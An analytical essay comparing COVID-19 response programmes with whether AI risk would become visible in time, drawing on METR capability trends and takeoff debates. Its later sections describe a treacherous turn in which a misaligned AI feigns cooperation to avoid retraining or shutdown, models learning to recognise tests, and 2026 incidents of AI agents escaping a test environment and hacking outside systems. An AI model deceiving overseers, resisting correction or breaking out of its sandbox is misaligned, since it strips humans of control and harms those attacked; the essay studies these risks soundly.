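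The vaccines took longer to arrive than most other items in the table. They seem fast because most people expected to wait years for them, whereas nurses needed masks in March, so masks seem slow. Both arrived too late for the first wave. Masks delivered in June were no use to people who had caught the virus in April, but the vaccines could still prevent most of the deaths that would otherwise have followed.

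### Testing

Scientists had working tests almost as soon as they had the virus's genetic sequence. A Berlin laboratory designed one that WHO published on 13 January. The test used PCR, a routine method that copies genetic material until a machine can detect it.

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) designed its own test, which the FDA authorized on 4 February. Most state laboratories that received the kits got positive results from samples containing no virus. CDC scientists later traced the errors to contamination in one component and a design fault in another. Hospitals and universities could have made their own tests, but once the government declared an emergency, they needed the FDA's permission to use them. This requirement, part of the emergency rules that later sped up the vaccines, slowed testing.

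At the end of February, officials let laboratories leave out the troublesome component and relaxed the rule on permission. By 26 February the CDC had tested only about 450 people, excluding those the government had flown home. South Korea, which authorized its first commercial test on the same day as the United States, had tested tens of thousands. The United States had relied on one test design from one laboratory, while Operation Warp Speed backed six vaccines.

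Britain's test worked, but the country had too few laboratories ready to run it. Hallett's seventh report, published in November 2026, found that ministers had no plan for expanding testing and did not know what public and private laboratories could already do, according to LBC's *Covid-19 testing failures left government ‘effectively blind’ during pandemic, inquiry finds*. In March 2020 Britain abandoned community testing and tracing because it lacked tests, equipment and capacity.

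On 2 April the health secretary, Matt Hancock, promised 100,000 tests a day by the end of the month. The government counted 122,000 on 30 April, but about a third of those were kits it had sent out rather than tests it had completed. Even without those kits, daily testing had grown several times over in a month. Much of the earlier delay was therefore avoidable.

Hallett judged the later system "extremely effective", LBC reports, but in March 2021 a committee of MPs found no clear evidence of how much it had achieved. More testing reduces infections only if officials also trace contacts and people stay at home, often at their own expense, whereas people have to do much less to get vaccinated.

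In the United States, the National Institutes of Health launched Rapid Acceleration of Diagnostics (RADx) in April 2020 with $1.5 billion from Congress. Like Operation Warp Speed, RADx backed many designs at once. It had experts question applicants closely, then funded the promising ones in stages and helped them with production. The programme contributed to 32 authorized products and more than 840 million tests, according to *Can Operation Warp Speed Serve as a Model for Accelerating Innovations*. But regulators did not authorize the first home test available without a prescription until 15 December, a day after the country began vaccinating. RADx developed new products quickly, but too late to help contain the virus that spring.

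### Protective equipment

Masks, gloves and aprons needed no research. In January 2020 the British government held about 400 million items for a flu pandemic, plus a smaller reserve for Brexit. Together the two stockpiles held two weeks' supply or less of most types, according to the National Audit Office's *The supply of personal protective equipment (PPE) during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020). The health department had reorganised the NHS's purchasing body in 2018 to save money, and had set it no targets for keeping supplies secure.

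The purchasing body began ordering more from its usual suppliers in February. In late March the department set up the Parallel Supply Chain, an emergency operation of about 450 people, to find and buy equipment. By the end of May it had ordered 14.6 billion items, but suppliers delivered fewer than one billion in April and May. On 21 April, the central stock of gowns would have met 3 per cent of one day's needs.

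More money could do little about this, because every government wanted the same goods. China makes most of the world's protective equipment, and its exports fell in February, while other countries restricted theirs. Compared with 2019, the department paid 166 per cent more for respirator masks and 1,310 per cent more for body bags. Between February and July it spent £12.5 billion on goods that would have cost £2.5 billion at the old prices. In the short run, paying more for a mask mostly takes it from another buyer, whereas paying early for a vaccine factory can produce extra doses.

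Protective equipment was also needed in far larger quantities than vaccines. The four UK nations gave about 132 million vaccinations in 2021, according to Healthcare Management's *Covid vaccine 'an extraordinary feat' but trust must be rebuilt, inquiry finds*. The health department ordered more than 200 times as many items of protective equipment in six months, because a nurse may need several new sets in a shift.

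No national body knew how much equipment each hospital already had. At first, all NHS trusts, which run hospitals, received the same amount. The National Audit Office found that daily stock figures became available only on 4 May. By the end of July, national schemes had supplied about 80 per cent of trusts' estimated needs and about 10 per cent of care providers'. In surveys that spring, at least 30 per cent of participating care workers, doctors and nurses said they had too little protection. Worried people may have been more likely to reply, but other accounts also describe shortages.

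According to Hallett's *Module 5 Report* (2026), the four governments spent about £14.9 billion on protective equipment and wasted almost £10 billion of it. Officials also created a "High Priority Lane" that favoured some suppliers with connections to the government. Hallett found no corruption in the final decisions but thought the lane should never have existed.

In her statement on the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 5 Report*, Hallett nevertheless says that ministers were right to risk public money. D'Souza and colleagues argue more generally that in a crisis, spending too little usually does far more harm than spending too much. This is a good defence of very large orders in April, but not of buying masks that did not meet the required standard or ordering without knowing what was in stock.

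### Treatments

The most useful early treatment came from RECOVERY, a trial that started with about £2 million. Peter Horby and Martin Landray of Oxford University set it up in March 2020 to test existing drugs on hospital patients. Doctors filled in a short online form, and a computer randomly assigned each patient to usual care, either alone or with one of the drugs. The researchers then counted the deaths in each group within 28 days, largely from records the NHS already kept. Britain's chief medical officers urged hospitals to take part, and 176 did.

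One of the drugs was dexamethasone, a cheap steroid that doctors had used for about 60 years. It suppresses the immune system, which can damage the lungs in severe COVID-19, but it might also have helped the virus spread through the body. Doctors therefore disagreed about using it. RECOVERY compared 2,104 patients who received it with 4,321 who received usual care.

| Patients' condition at the start | Deaths with dexamethasone | Deaths with usual care |
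|---|---|---|
| On a ventilator | 29.3% | 41.4% |
| Receiving oxygen without a ventilator | 23.3% | 26.2% |
| Not receiving oxygen | 17.8% | 14.0% |

For patients on ventilators, the drug prevented about one death for every eight people treated. It did not help those who needed no oxygen and may have harmed them, though that difference could be due to chance. The researchers announced the result on 16 June, 89 days after enrolling their first patient. NHS hospitals could start using the drug that afternoon because they already had it in stock and had lacked only a reliable comparison showing that it worked.

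RECOVERY also kept doctors from wasting time on drugs that did not work. The FDA had authorized hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, for COVID-19 in late March. On 5 June RECOVERY reported that the drug did not reduce deaths, and ten days later the FDA withdrew the authorization. The GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* warns that using an old drug for a new disease can create shortages for patients who normally rely on it.

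Few other trials were as useful. Kevin Bugin and Janet Woodcock, both of the FDA, examined 2,895 treatment groups in registered COVID-19 trials and found that only about 5 per cent were in trials that were randomized and large enough to give a reliable answer. By August 2020, more than 70,000 Americans had received blood plasma from people who had recovered, in a programme with no comparison group. RECOVERY later found that plasma did not reduce deaths among hospital patients. The United States had plenty of patients and researchers but was slow to organise them. Its effort to do so, ACTIV, eventually ran nine shared trial plans that compared several drugs with one group of untreated patients.

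Antibody drugs were developed quickly, but new variants of the virus became resistant to them. Eli Lilly found an antibody that blocked the virus in the blood of a recovered patient and gave it to the first volunteers on 1 June 2020. The American government used much the same methods for these drugs as for vaccines. The FDA authorized Lilly's drug on 9 November, but in April 2021 it revoked the authorization for using the antibody alone because too many variants could resist it. A combination from Regeneron cut hospital admissions and deaths by about 70 per cent in people at high risk, but it did not work against Omicron, which spread that winter.

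A drug of this kind contains one or two antibodies, each of which attaches to one small part of the virus. If that part changes, the drug may fail. A vaccine makes the body produce many different antibodies, as well as immune cells that recognise other parts of the spike protein. So although Omicron could infect many vaccinated people, the vaccines still prevented most severe illness. That protection was partly luck. D'Souza and colleagues note that Operation Warp Speed chose not to fund vaccines designed to withstand variants, which might have delayed the first doses.

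New pills took longer. Pfizer's Paxlovid, which greatly reduced hospital admissions, reached patients in December 2021. Pfizer's chemists also had a head start, because they had designed a related drug against SARS in 2003.

### Income support

Governments were quickest at sending money. President Trump signed the CARES Act, a package worth about $2.2 trillion, on 27 March 2020. Most American adults were entitled to $1,200, and the first payments reached bank accounts about two weeks later. By the end of May, the government had made about 160 million payments worth $269 billion.

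The tax authority already had many people's bank details because it sends them refunds. It paid those people first, while others waited for a cheque or a card. It made mistakes, including more than a million payments to people who had died, but the system worked well for most of the population.

Unemployment benefits in the same law were much harder to deliver. Congress added a flat $600 a week, largely because many state computer systems were too old to work out a percentage of each person's former wage. The law also covered self-employed people for the first time, and in many states they waited until May or later for their benefits. States had to build a new system for them, whereas the tax authority didn't need a new one to send the $1,200 payments. Urgency and funding can't explain the difference, because Congress approved both kinds of help on the same day.

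Britain's furlough scheme, which paid most of the wages of people whose employers had no work for them, also used an existing system. It relied on payroll records that employers already sent to the tax office, and it opened to claims a month after ministers announced it on 20 March.

### When does a crash programme make sense?

D'Souza and colleagues suggest five conditions for a programme like Operation Warp Speed.

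1. The problem is of national importance, and the government treats it as a top priority.
2. It is urgent. Losses mount every week, and a solution may be worth much less after a certain date.
3. Solving it takes unusual coordination between government departments and industry.
4. The technical goal is well defined, so that everyone can tell whether a product meets it.
5. The commercial market will not deliver a solution in time, because much of the benefit goes to people other than the buyer, or because companies earn about the same whether they deliver now or years later.

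The vaccines met all five. Slaoui and Perna had a deadline, a target number of doses and an agreed standard of success. Without public money, few companies would have built factories so early.

But the conditions do not explain why the other efforts were slower. Tests and protective equipment were as urgent as vaccines and needed even more coordination. A mask is also easier to specify than a vaccine, although officials changed their guidance on protective equipment 30 times between January and July 2020. The conditions are more useful for deciding whether to start a crash programme than for predicting how quickly it will work.

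D'Souza and colleagues also distinguish between innovation missions, which develop a new technology, and infrastructure missions, which deploy an existing one across a country. Supplying masks was more like building a railway than inventing a vaccine, so it needed factories, warehouses and good records more than research.

The condition that the goal be well defined also depends on how mature the technology is. NASA and the US Defense Department measure maturity with technology readiness levels, which run from 1 to 9. At level 1, scientists have observed the basic principles. Around level 3, they have shown in a laboratory that the idea can work, and by level 6 they have a prototype that works in realistic conditions. At level 9, the technology is in use. In the version for medicines, level 6 roughly corresponds to the first human trials, level 7 to the next round, and level 8 to large trials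 and approval.

D'Souza and colleagues put mRNA vaccines at about level 6 or 7 just before the pandemic. Moderna had tested several in people, but nobody had completed a large trial or obtained a licence. The basic problems had been solved, and most of the remaining work was expensive testing and production, which money could speed up. Nobody would have known which factory to build if the vaccines had been at level 2, while at level 9 companies would already have been selling similar vaccines and the government could have ordered more.

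The right level is easier to see in hindsight. Some experts in 2020 thought mRNA vaccines had almost no chance of success, partly because DNA vaccines had been disappointing a decade earlier. A higher level also doesn't guarantee speed. Masks and PCR tests both came late, even though they were already in everyday use.

### Can a crash programme create new science?

D'Souza and colleagues claim that crash programmes can apply new science but rarely generate it. Their main evidence comes from the Second World War, when a US army commission developed the country's first licensed flu vaccine in less than two years, while a similar American effort against anthrax failed.

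British scientists had isolated the human flu virus in 1933, and others soon learned to grow it in hens' eggs, so the commission mainly had to purify the virus, make the vaccine in bulk and test whether it worked. In the commission's late 1943 trial of about 12,500 men in army training units, the vaccine cut flu cases by about 70 per cent. Four years later the vaccine failed because the virus had changed, much as changes in the COVID-19 virus stopped the antibody drugs from working.

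Farmers already had an anthrax vaccine for livestock, but it contained live bacteria and was too risky for people. A safer vaccine needed the substance that provokes immunity, which scientists did not identify until 1946. The United States licensed a human vaccine in 1970.

The comparison supports the claim, but a flu vaccine was also easier to test than an anthrax vaccine. Flu spreads through army camps every few winters, so the commission could test its vaccine quickly. Anthrax is rare in people, so a wartime team would have struggled to prove that even a good vaccine worked. The COVID-19 vaccines could also be tested quickly, because so many people were catching the disease.

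HIV is a stronger example of the limits of urgency. In 1984 the US health secretary, Margaret Heckler, hoped to have a vaccine ready for testing in about two years. Researchers have since had a clear goal, large budgets and many places to run trials, but there is still no licensed vaccine. HIV mutates very quickly and stays hidden in the body's own cells, and researchers do not yet know how to make a vaccine that reliably overcomes these problems.

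The Manhattan Project, the American programme to build an atomic bomb, looks like a counterexample. Scientists discovered nuclear fission only in December 1938. When the army took charge in 1942, nobody had produced a controlled chain reaction, and plutonium existed only in tiny quantities. The technology was perhaps at level 2 or 3. Three years later the United States had two kinds of working bomb.

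The project also produced new science. In 1944 its researchers found that plutonium from their reactors would start reacting too early in the bomb they had planned. They abandoned that design and worked out how to crush a ball of plutonium evenly with explosives, which nobody had done before.

So a crash programme can start from much less than mRNA vaccines had in 2020. But the physicists had a reliable theory, which they used to work out that a bomb was probably possible and roughly how much material it would need. They could also check most of their calculations with experiments. Researchers working on anthrax or HIV had nothing comparable, because nobody can calculate from basic principles how the human immune system will respond to a new vaccine. A low readiness level may therefore matter less where researchers can use good theory to decide what to try.

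The Manhattan Project's speed was also expensive, and D'Souza and colleagues put the cost at $37 billion in 2023 prices. The project still missed its original purpose. Its founders wanted a bomb before Nazi Germany had one, but Germany surrendered two months before the first test. Germany had never come close to building a bomb, but if it had built one in 1944, even this programme would have been too late.

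### What the fast efforts had in common

The efforts that worked quickly began with a nearly finished solution and did not depend on a single attempt or a new delivery system. Dexamethasone was already in hospitals, the RECOVERY trial tested several drugs at once, and the tax authority could already pay people. Vaccine developers had years of research behind them, several candidates, and most of 2020 to expand production. The United States had prepared least for giving out the doses, and it struggled to do so when they arrived.

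The slow efforts each lacked at least one of these advantages. The CDC had no second test, and Britain had too few laboratories and no good record of its masks. Antibody drugs were fast, with the FDA authorizing the first about a month before the first vaccine, but the virus could evade them more easily than it could evade vaccines. Fixing some of these weaknesses would have required scientific advances, but better stock records and agreements with private laboratories would have been cheap before 2020.

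Priorities may explain part of the difference. American programmes for tests and treatments had smaller budgets and looser management than the vaccine programme. D'Souza and colleagues think the record of these programmes is mixed and needs more study. RADx, the testing programme, might have delivered home tests by the autumn if it had had the money and authority that Slaoui and Perna had for vaccines.

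A handful of efforts cannot establish a general rule, especially when two governments ran most of them against the same virus. The historical record adds only limited evidence. D'Souza and colleagues list just seven American innovation missions, which they chose by asking a chatbot for candidates and removing the unsuitable ones, a method they admit is subjective. One of the seven, the Strategic Defense Initiative, spent $63 billion in 2023 prices without producing the missile shield President Reagan wanted. It is also much easier to find groundwork behind a success after the fact than to count the well-prepared projects that failed.

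The evidence suggests that a late effort cannot count on finding a workable design in time. Every effort that helped in 2020 began with one, and the Manhattan Project needed three years even with a sound theory and an enormous budget.

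## Would AI risk become visible before it was too late to act?

A late response works only if the date the threat becomes concrete (*c*) plus the time needed to respond (*r*) falls before the point of no return (*n*). In 2020 the vaccine response took about eleven months, from the posting of the virus's genetic sequence to the first dose of Britain's vaccination programme. Nobody can put a date on *c* or *n* for AI, but researchers measure how fast AI is improving, which makes it possible to estimate how early a warning would have to come if the response again took eleven months.

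### Eleven months of AI progress

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures their ability by *time horizon*. It gives each model many tasks, mostly in software, and compares the model's results with the time skilled people needed for each task. A model with a 50 per cent time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, though the model itself may need only minutes.

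METR's original chart showed time horizons doubling about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). At that rate, the horizon would grow nearly sevenfold in eleven months (2^(11/4) ≈ 6.7).

| Doubling time | Doublings in 11 months | Rise in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months (a hypothetical slowdown) | 0.9 | 1.9 times |
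| 4 months | 2.75 | 6.7 times |
| 109 days | 3.1 | 8.4 times |
| 89 days | 3.8 | 13.5 times |

Both figures in days are METR's own estimates of the trend since 2024. The shorter one comes from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which used a different set of tasks. Although the models were the same, the change in tasks lowered the estimates for two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 by 35 and 57 per cent and raised the estimate for the newer GPT-5 by 55 per cent, which made the trend steeper.

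The calculation also works backwards. Suppose loss of control became possible once AI systems could complete tasks that take a skilled person a working month, or about 160 hours. This number is only an illustration, since nobody knows the real one or whether a single number exists. If the time horizon doubles every four months, it grows 6.7-fold during an eleven-month response, so the threat would have to be concrete by the time the horizon reached about 24 hours. If it doubles every 89 days, the threat would have to be concrete at about 12 hours. Each extra month of response time lowers the 24-hour figure by 16 per cent.

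To escape control, a system would need a propensity to undermine people and the access to do it, as well as the ability, so a system with seven times the horizon is not seven times as likely to escape. Safeguards may also improve during the same eleven months. The doubling time could lengthen if chips or data ran short, or shorten if AI took over more of the research.

Equal multiples on this scale can also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are all about equally hard for AI. The tenfold step from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than the tenfold step from 30 minutes to 5 hours. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reported that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per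 cent in every version of the analysis, but that the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At a four-month doubling time, that error equals nearly five months of progress.

On 20 November 2026, METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Newsroom America reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially but that models remain weaker at tasks requiring judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff found none of them useful.

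Whether such tests reflect real work is also disputed. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data that OpenAI and Google released on how their own staff use AI. At an 80 per cent success rate, he puts the horizon on real tasks at about 16 minutes for OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear instructions and faulty tools, and 9 minutes for Google. Estimates based on METR's tests are 33 and 41 times higher, respectively. He also finds that OpenAI's real-work horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than those tests would predict. Part of the gap arises because METR measures task length by how long a generally skilled programmer takes, and a specialist may be up to ten times faster.

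If Naam is right about the level but not the growth, the warning would leave governments only about 20 more months, because a 33-fold gap is about five doublings of four months each. If he is right about the growth too, they may have many years. However, researchers may give better models harder jobs, which would hide some of the progress in his data.

### The models outsiders cannot see

Another investigation that month suggested the opposite. METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found the models' test scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (plausible range 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research.

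The strongest of these models were not public. Anthropic had finished training one in July and still had not released it when METR published its report in November. At a four-month doubling time, a government that tested only public models would have been about one doubling behind. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at the public models could argue that, apart from one jump, the pace had not changed at all. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors to themselves.)

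Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic also removed from the public version much of the evidence METR found most convincing, so readers have to rely heavily on METR's judgment. In January 2020, by contrast, any laboratory with the sequence could check what the virus was.

### What would people see?

The danger would be easiest to recognise if it appeared as a series of accidents that grew worse as AI systems became more capable. An AI agent might wipe a company's records one year and disrupt a national payment system the next. The hacking incidents of 2026, in which autonomous agents broke into outside computer systems, are the closest example so far.

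Such accidents give a usable signal because the harm is public and people investigate it, but it may still be hard to agree on the cause. An agent that breaks into a bank may have misunderstood its task, followed a criminal's instructions, or pursued an aim its developers never intended. Only the last is evidence of misalignment. Survivable accidents can also reassure officials, who after ten incidents with modest damage have some reason to expect the same from the next.

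A system that behaved well until it could win would give much less warning. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this a "treacherous turn" in *Superintelligence* (2014). Suppose a misaligned system understands that its developers will retrain it or switch it off if it misbehaves. To get what it wants later, it does best to cooperate until it is too strong for anyone to stop. In the meantime, its record improves as it gets smarter, so its developers conclude that smarter systems are safer and trust it most just before it turns on them.

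People could then learn nothing from good behaviour, but they might get a signal in other ways. Researchers might learn to read a model's aims from its internal workings. A less capable system might also try to deceive people too early and fail, since thinking of deception probably takes less skill than doing it well for months. How often that would happen depends on how quickly systems pass from one level of skill to the other. A failed attempt would be very valuable evidence if people recognised it, but they could also mistake it for an ordinary fault, fix it and carry on.

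A third possibility is that people lose influence gradually rather than through a single event. In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano described a world in which people use AI to pursue whatever they can measure. A police force might reduce reported crime instead of actual crime, and an investment fund might increase its clients' wealth on paper while the clients lose any real control over it. Each system appears to work, but people slowly lose the ability to understand or correct the systems as a whole. Christiano also described a more abrupt ending, in which many automated systems fail together during a war or another crisis.

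Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues took the gradual version further in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that governments and companies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI can do the work and fund the state, they have less reason to serve people, even if no AI system is trying to seize power. A government that depends less on its citizens can more easily ignore them when they ask it to change course.

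This process would leave plenty of evidence, such as a falling share of income going to workers, but no sign as clear as a full hospital ward. Falling wages have many possible causes, and most of the steps would benefit whoever took them, at least at first. The point of no return might pass while many people were getting richer. People would have more time to act on this danger than on the other two, but less reason to act on any particular day.

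### Yudkowsky and the fire alarm

Well before COVID-19, people disagreed about whether there would be a warning of AI risk. The best-known pessimistic argument is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people at most kinds of thinking.) Yudkowsky begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Students who were alone reported the smoke 75 per cent of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored it reported it only 10 per cent of the time.

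Yudkowsky thinks the students were more afraid of looking foolish than of the fire. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke is, but it makes leaving the building socially safe because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it. He argues that AI will produce plenty of warning signs, but never one that makes it socially safe to act in the same way.

One of his reasons is that even leading experts often fail to see a breakthrough coming. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he produced one. People outside the leading project know even less than those inside it, and they judge how difficult a breakthrough will be by the tools they have now.

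In his view, AI experts had not thought much about the question either. He once asked a panel of them to name the least impressive thing they were sure AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two offered tentative answers. In a survey, researchers gave machines an even chance of outdoing people at everything within 44 years when the question mentioned "tasks", but within 121 years when it mentioned "occupations".

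His other main reason is that people can explain away any AI achievement by concluding that the task was easy. Some had expected that beating the world chess champion would require something close to general intelligence, but when a computer did it in 1997, chess turned out to be easier than they had thought.

The argument has held up only partly. Yudkowsky expected that saying AGI was ten years away would become acceptable only very shortly before AGI arrived. By 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was publicly calling for AI companies to slow down, with support from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. So either people began speaking openly earlier than Yudkowsky expected, or AGI is very close. But there was still no agreement, as Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump both rejected the call, The Indian Express reports.

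A reader of the essay pointed out that people respond to fire alarms partly because schools drill them to. Perhaps governments or companies could choose a sign in advance, even a slightly arbitrary one, and practise responding to it. Anthropic has tried something like this by committing, as Rodriguez describes it, to have stronger security and monitoring in place by the time AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August 2026 the company said it had not reached that point. METR then estimated that the overall speed-up was about twofold, with a range from 1.3 to 3, and thought that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of it. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, concluded that Anthropic had probably already passed that point.

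This is strong evidence for Yudkowsky's view that people will always be able to argue about the warning signs. Anthropic had chosen the sign in advance and given outsiders unusual access to its data, but it was still unclear whether the sign had appeared. Choosing it in advance at least gave people something definite to argue about, and it led to an investigation that might not otherwise have happened.

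Yudkowsky also doubts that an alarm would help much. His "law of continued failure" is that an institution incompetent enough to make a gross mistake will not become competent after the next disaster. The pandemic partly supports this. Britain's government was slow to act in February 2020 and again that autumn. But its Vaccine Taskforce did well once outside experts were running it, so a government that does most things badly can still do one thing well if it puts the right people in charge.

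### Krakovna, Shah and the two-month delay

Victoria Krakovna's 2020 post *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* argued that a slow takeoff might not be much safer than a fast one unless institutions improved. Measures that work on today's AI may fail on more general systems, just as some lessons from SARS did not carry over to COVID-19. Krakovna also expected Yudkowsky's argument to hold in a slow takeoff. In March 2020 people were still comparing the virus to flu, and wanting to act early looked like panic.

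Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, replied that most institutions had acted within about two months, between mid-January and mid-March. That was too slow for a virus but would be fast enough for AI if the important decisions were spread over several years. The difference in growth rates supports his argument. In two months, a virus that doubles every three days goes through 20 doublings, enough to turn one infection into a million, while AI with a four-month doubling time goes through half a doubling, a rise of about 40 per cent.

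But Shah's two months cover only the time governments took to start responding. Lockdowns could begin within days of a decision because they needed no new technology, while the vaccines took most of a year even with years of research behind them. If making AI safe turns out to require new science, the two months matter much less than the years that follow. Shah also noted that AI might never produce a moment of crisis like March 2020, so governments might take longer than two months to react.

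He said he would be pessimistic about a plan that relied on noticing failures in powerful AI systems and then mobilizing institutions quickly. He hoped researchers would learn from the failures of weaker systems and prevent the dangerous ones from being built. He expected the underlying causes of misalignment to stay much the same as systems improved, so that a solution found early would still be useful later, but Krakovna was less sure of this.

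Shah's optimism about institutions was also limited. He was prepared to argue that the probability of extinction in a slow takeoff is below 80 per cent, and probably below 50, because people could agree not to build powerful AI if alignment proved impossible.

Another reader objected that the pandemic looked more like a fast takeoff, because the virus appeared suddenly, whereas in a slow takeoff everyone would see AI changing the economy for years. Krakovna partly agreed. She thought the response in 2020 was the better comparison for a takeoff lasting months, and the poor preparation before 2020 for one lasting years. This useful distinction does not make the record more encouraging, because governments did worse at preparing in the years before the pandemic than at responding in the months after it began.

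According to a comment on Krakovna's post, governments generally reacted faster to the Omicron variant than to the original virus, although several banned travel when Omicron was already spreading at home. Institutions may therefore get better with practice, at least at handling threats that resemble the last one. Small AI accidents could provide that practice, but only for the kinds of failure they reveal.

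### Schubert, Barnett and a revoked order

Schubert argued against assuming that people will sleepwalk into disaster, though his argument allows that they sometimes do. In *Sleepwalk bias, self-defeating predictions and existential risk*, he suggested that forecasters expect roughly the same amount of sleepwalking for every threat, when in fact people respond well to some threats and terribly to others. Forecasters should therefore judge each threat separately. It would be hard to sleepwalk through a run of accidents but easy to sleepwalk through a gradual loss of influence.

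Schubert also saw a risk in his own argument. An optimistic forecast can help cause a disaster by making people relax, just as a gloomy one can prevent it by making them act.

In November 2023, Barnett applied Schubert's argument to AI. He thought many writers on AI risk had assumed an "inattentive humanity", and that Yudkowsky's version of this assumption depended on an old picture of how AI would arrive. In a 2011 debate, Yudkowsky had imagined a small team working in a basement until its AI began to improve itself, after which everything would happen within weeks or hours. Nobody would regulate such a technology in time. But AI has developed in public, inside some of the world's best-known companies.

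Barnett forecast a 60 to 90 per cent chance that before 2035 the United States would adopt AI safety regulations with sensible requirements for detecting deception in the most powerful models. Developers might have to test a model in a realistic simulation, for example, or use a second model as a lie detector. He did not claim that these methods would catch every deception.

His leading example of society's response was an executive order that President Biden had signed two days earlier, on 30 October 2023. It required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, which Operation Warp Speed had used to speed up vaccine supplies. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

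This does not refute the forecast, which has eight years left. Barnett was right that people would pay attention before AI had done much harm, which the fire alarm argument had given little reason to expect. But he treated the order as a sign of where policy was heading, and the order lasted less than fifteen months. Britain's pandemic plans had the same weakness, since officials had accepted the warnings and then moved on to other work. *How humanity would respond to slow takeoff* predicts that AI will become a partisan issue as soon as it affects politics. If so, one president's rules will often last only until the next president takes office.

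Barnett worried less about inaction than about clumsy rules. He pointed to a 1998 American copyright law that made it illegal to get around digital locks, even when the copying was legal, and that may have discouraged research on computer security. A hurried response to an AI accident could be clumsy too, and might satisfy the public with tests that a deceptive system could pass.

### From a warning shot to a correction

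*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which the philosopher Joe Carlsmith first released in 2021, is a careful account of what would have to happen after a warning. It divides the danger into six steps and assigns each a probability, assuming the earlier ones have happened. At the fourth step, misaligned AI systems seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage. At the fifth, this power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.

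He put the probability of getting from the fourth step to the fifth at 40 per cent, which leaves a 60 per cent chance that people would regain control after an enormous and visible failure. Yudkowsky would give lower odds, but even 60 per cent is poor for a plan that depends on waiting for the failure.

Carlsmith expects weaker systems to misbehave before stronger ones do, which would give people a chance to learn. He calls noticing and fixing such failures "correction". But people may notice a problem without knowing how to solve it, and competition may lead companies to keep using systems they know are flawed. A fix may also only appear to work. If developers train a model until it stops misbehaving in tests, they may have given it better aims or only taught it to recognise tests. Accidents would stop for a while in either case.

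His numbers are personal judgments, and he later raised his overall estimate of the risk from about 5 per cent to more than 10. The structure is more useful than the numbers because it separates receiving a warning from responding in a way that removes the cause, while the phrase "warning shot" covers both. After Sputnik, a popular example of a successful warning shot, the United States mostly responded by spending more on science and rockets, which engineers already knew how to use. With AI, the extra money would have to produce an understanding that nobody has yet.

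### Facts about AI and facts about institutions

The largest disagreements in this exchange are about AI rather than government competence. Shah could tolerate a two-month delay because he expected the dangerous period to last years. In 2011, Yudkowsky expected it to last weeks or hours, in which case even Taiwan's government, which inspected flights from Wuhan on the first day, would be too slow. Evidence about COVID-19 cannot settle which of them is right.

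The treacherous turn also raises mainly technical questions. Whether weak systems will reveal the aims of strong ones depends on how training shapes a model and how early it learns to hide its aims. Shah and Krakovna's disagreement about whether early lessons will still apply is mainly technical too. Researchers can study these questions now by deliberately building small misaligned models and checking whether their tests detect the misalignment.

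COVID-19 offers mixed evidence on the disagreements about institutions. Britain locked down after a forecast, when it had recorded 55 deaths, which counts against the simple view that people will ignore a danger until it kills them. But the pandemic also counts against Barnett's confidence that attention leads to sensible policy, since ministers who had acted too late to stop the first wave let a second one grow. Schubert is right that the result varies with the type of danger. Governments acted when the harm was near, easy to count and certain to get worse within weeks. A run of AI accidents might meet those conditions, but the other two forms of the danger probably would not.

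The date on which the threat from AI becomes concrete depends partly on disclosure rules, because outsiders can see how fast AI is improving only if companies let them. A government could also delay the point of no return if it could make developers stop, which would gain time for other measures. Governments did not have this option with COVID-19, because they could not pause the virus while vaccines were developed. A late response to AI is therefore more promising than the vaccine timetable suggests, provided that the warning comes while the systems can still be stopped.

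AI risk seems fairly likely to become visible in time if takeoff lasts years and systems fail openly before they can hide their failures. It is unlikely to if takeoff is fast or if systems learn to conceal their aims early. Nobody can yet say which case is more likely, so a government that waits to find out is relying on the favourable one.

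## What did the AI incidents of 2026 set in motion?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched its own records and found that its models had broken into three organisations' systems. The damage was modest, so the incidents came close to the warning shot that optimists hope for. Both companies reacted within days and paused part of their work for a few weeks. By early December, Congress had passed no law in response.

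### The attack on Hugging Face

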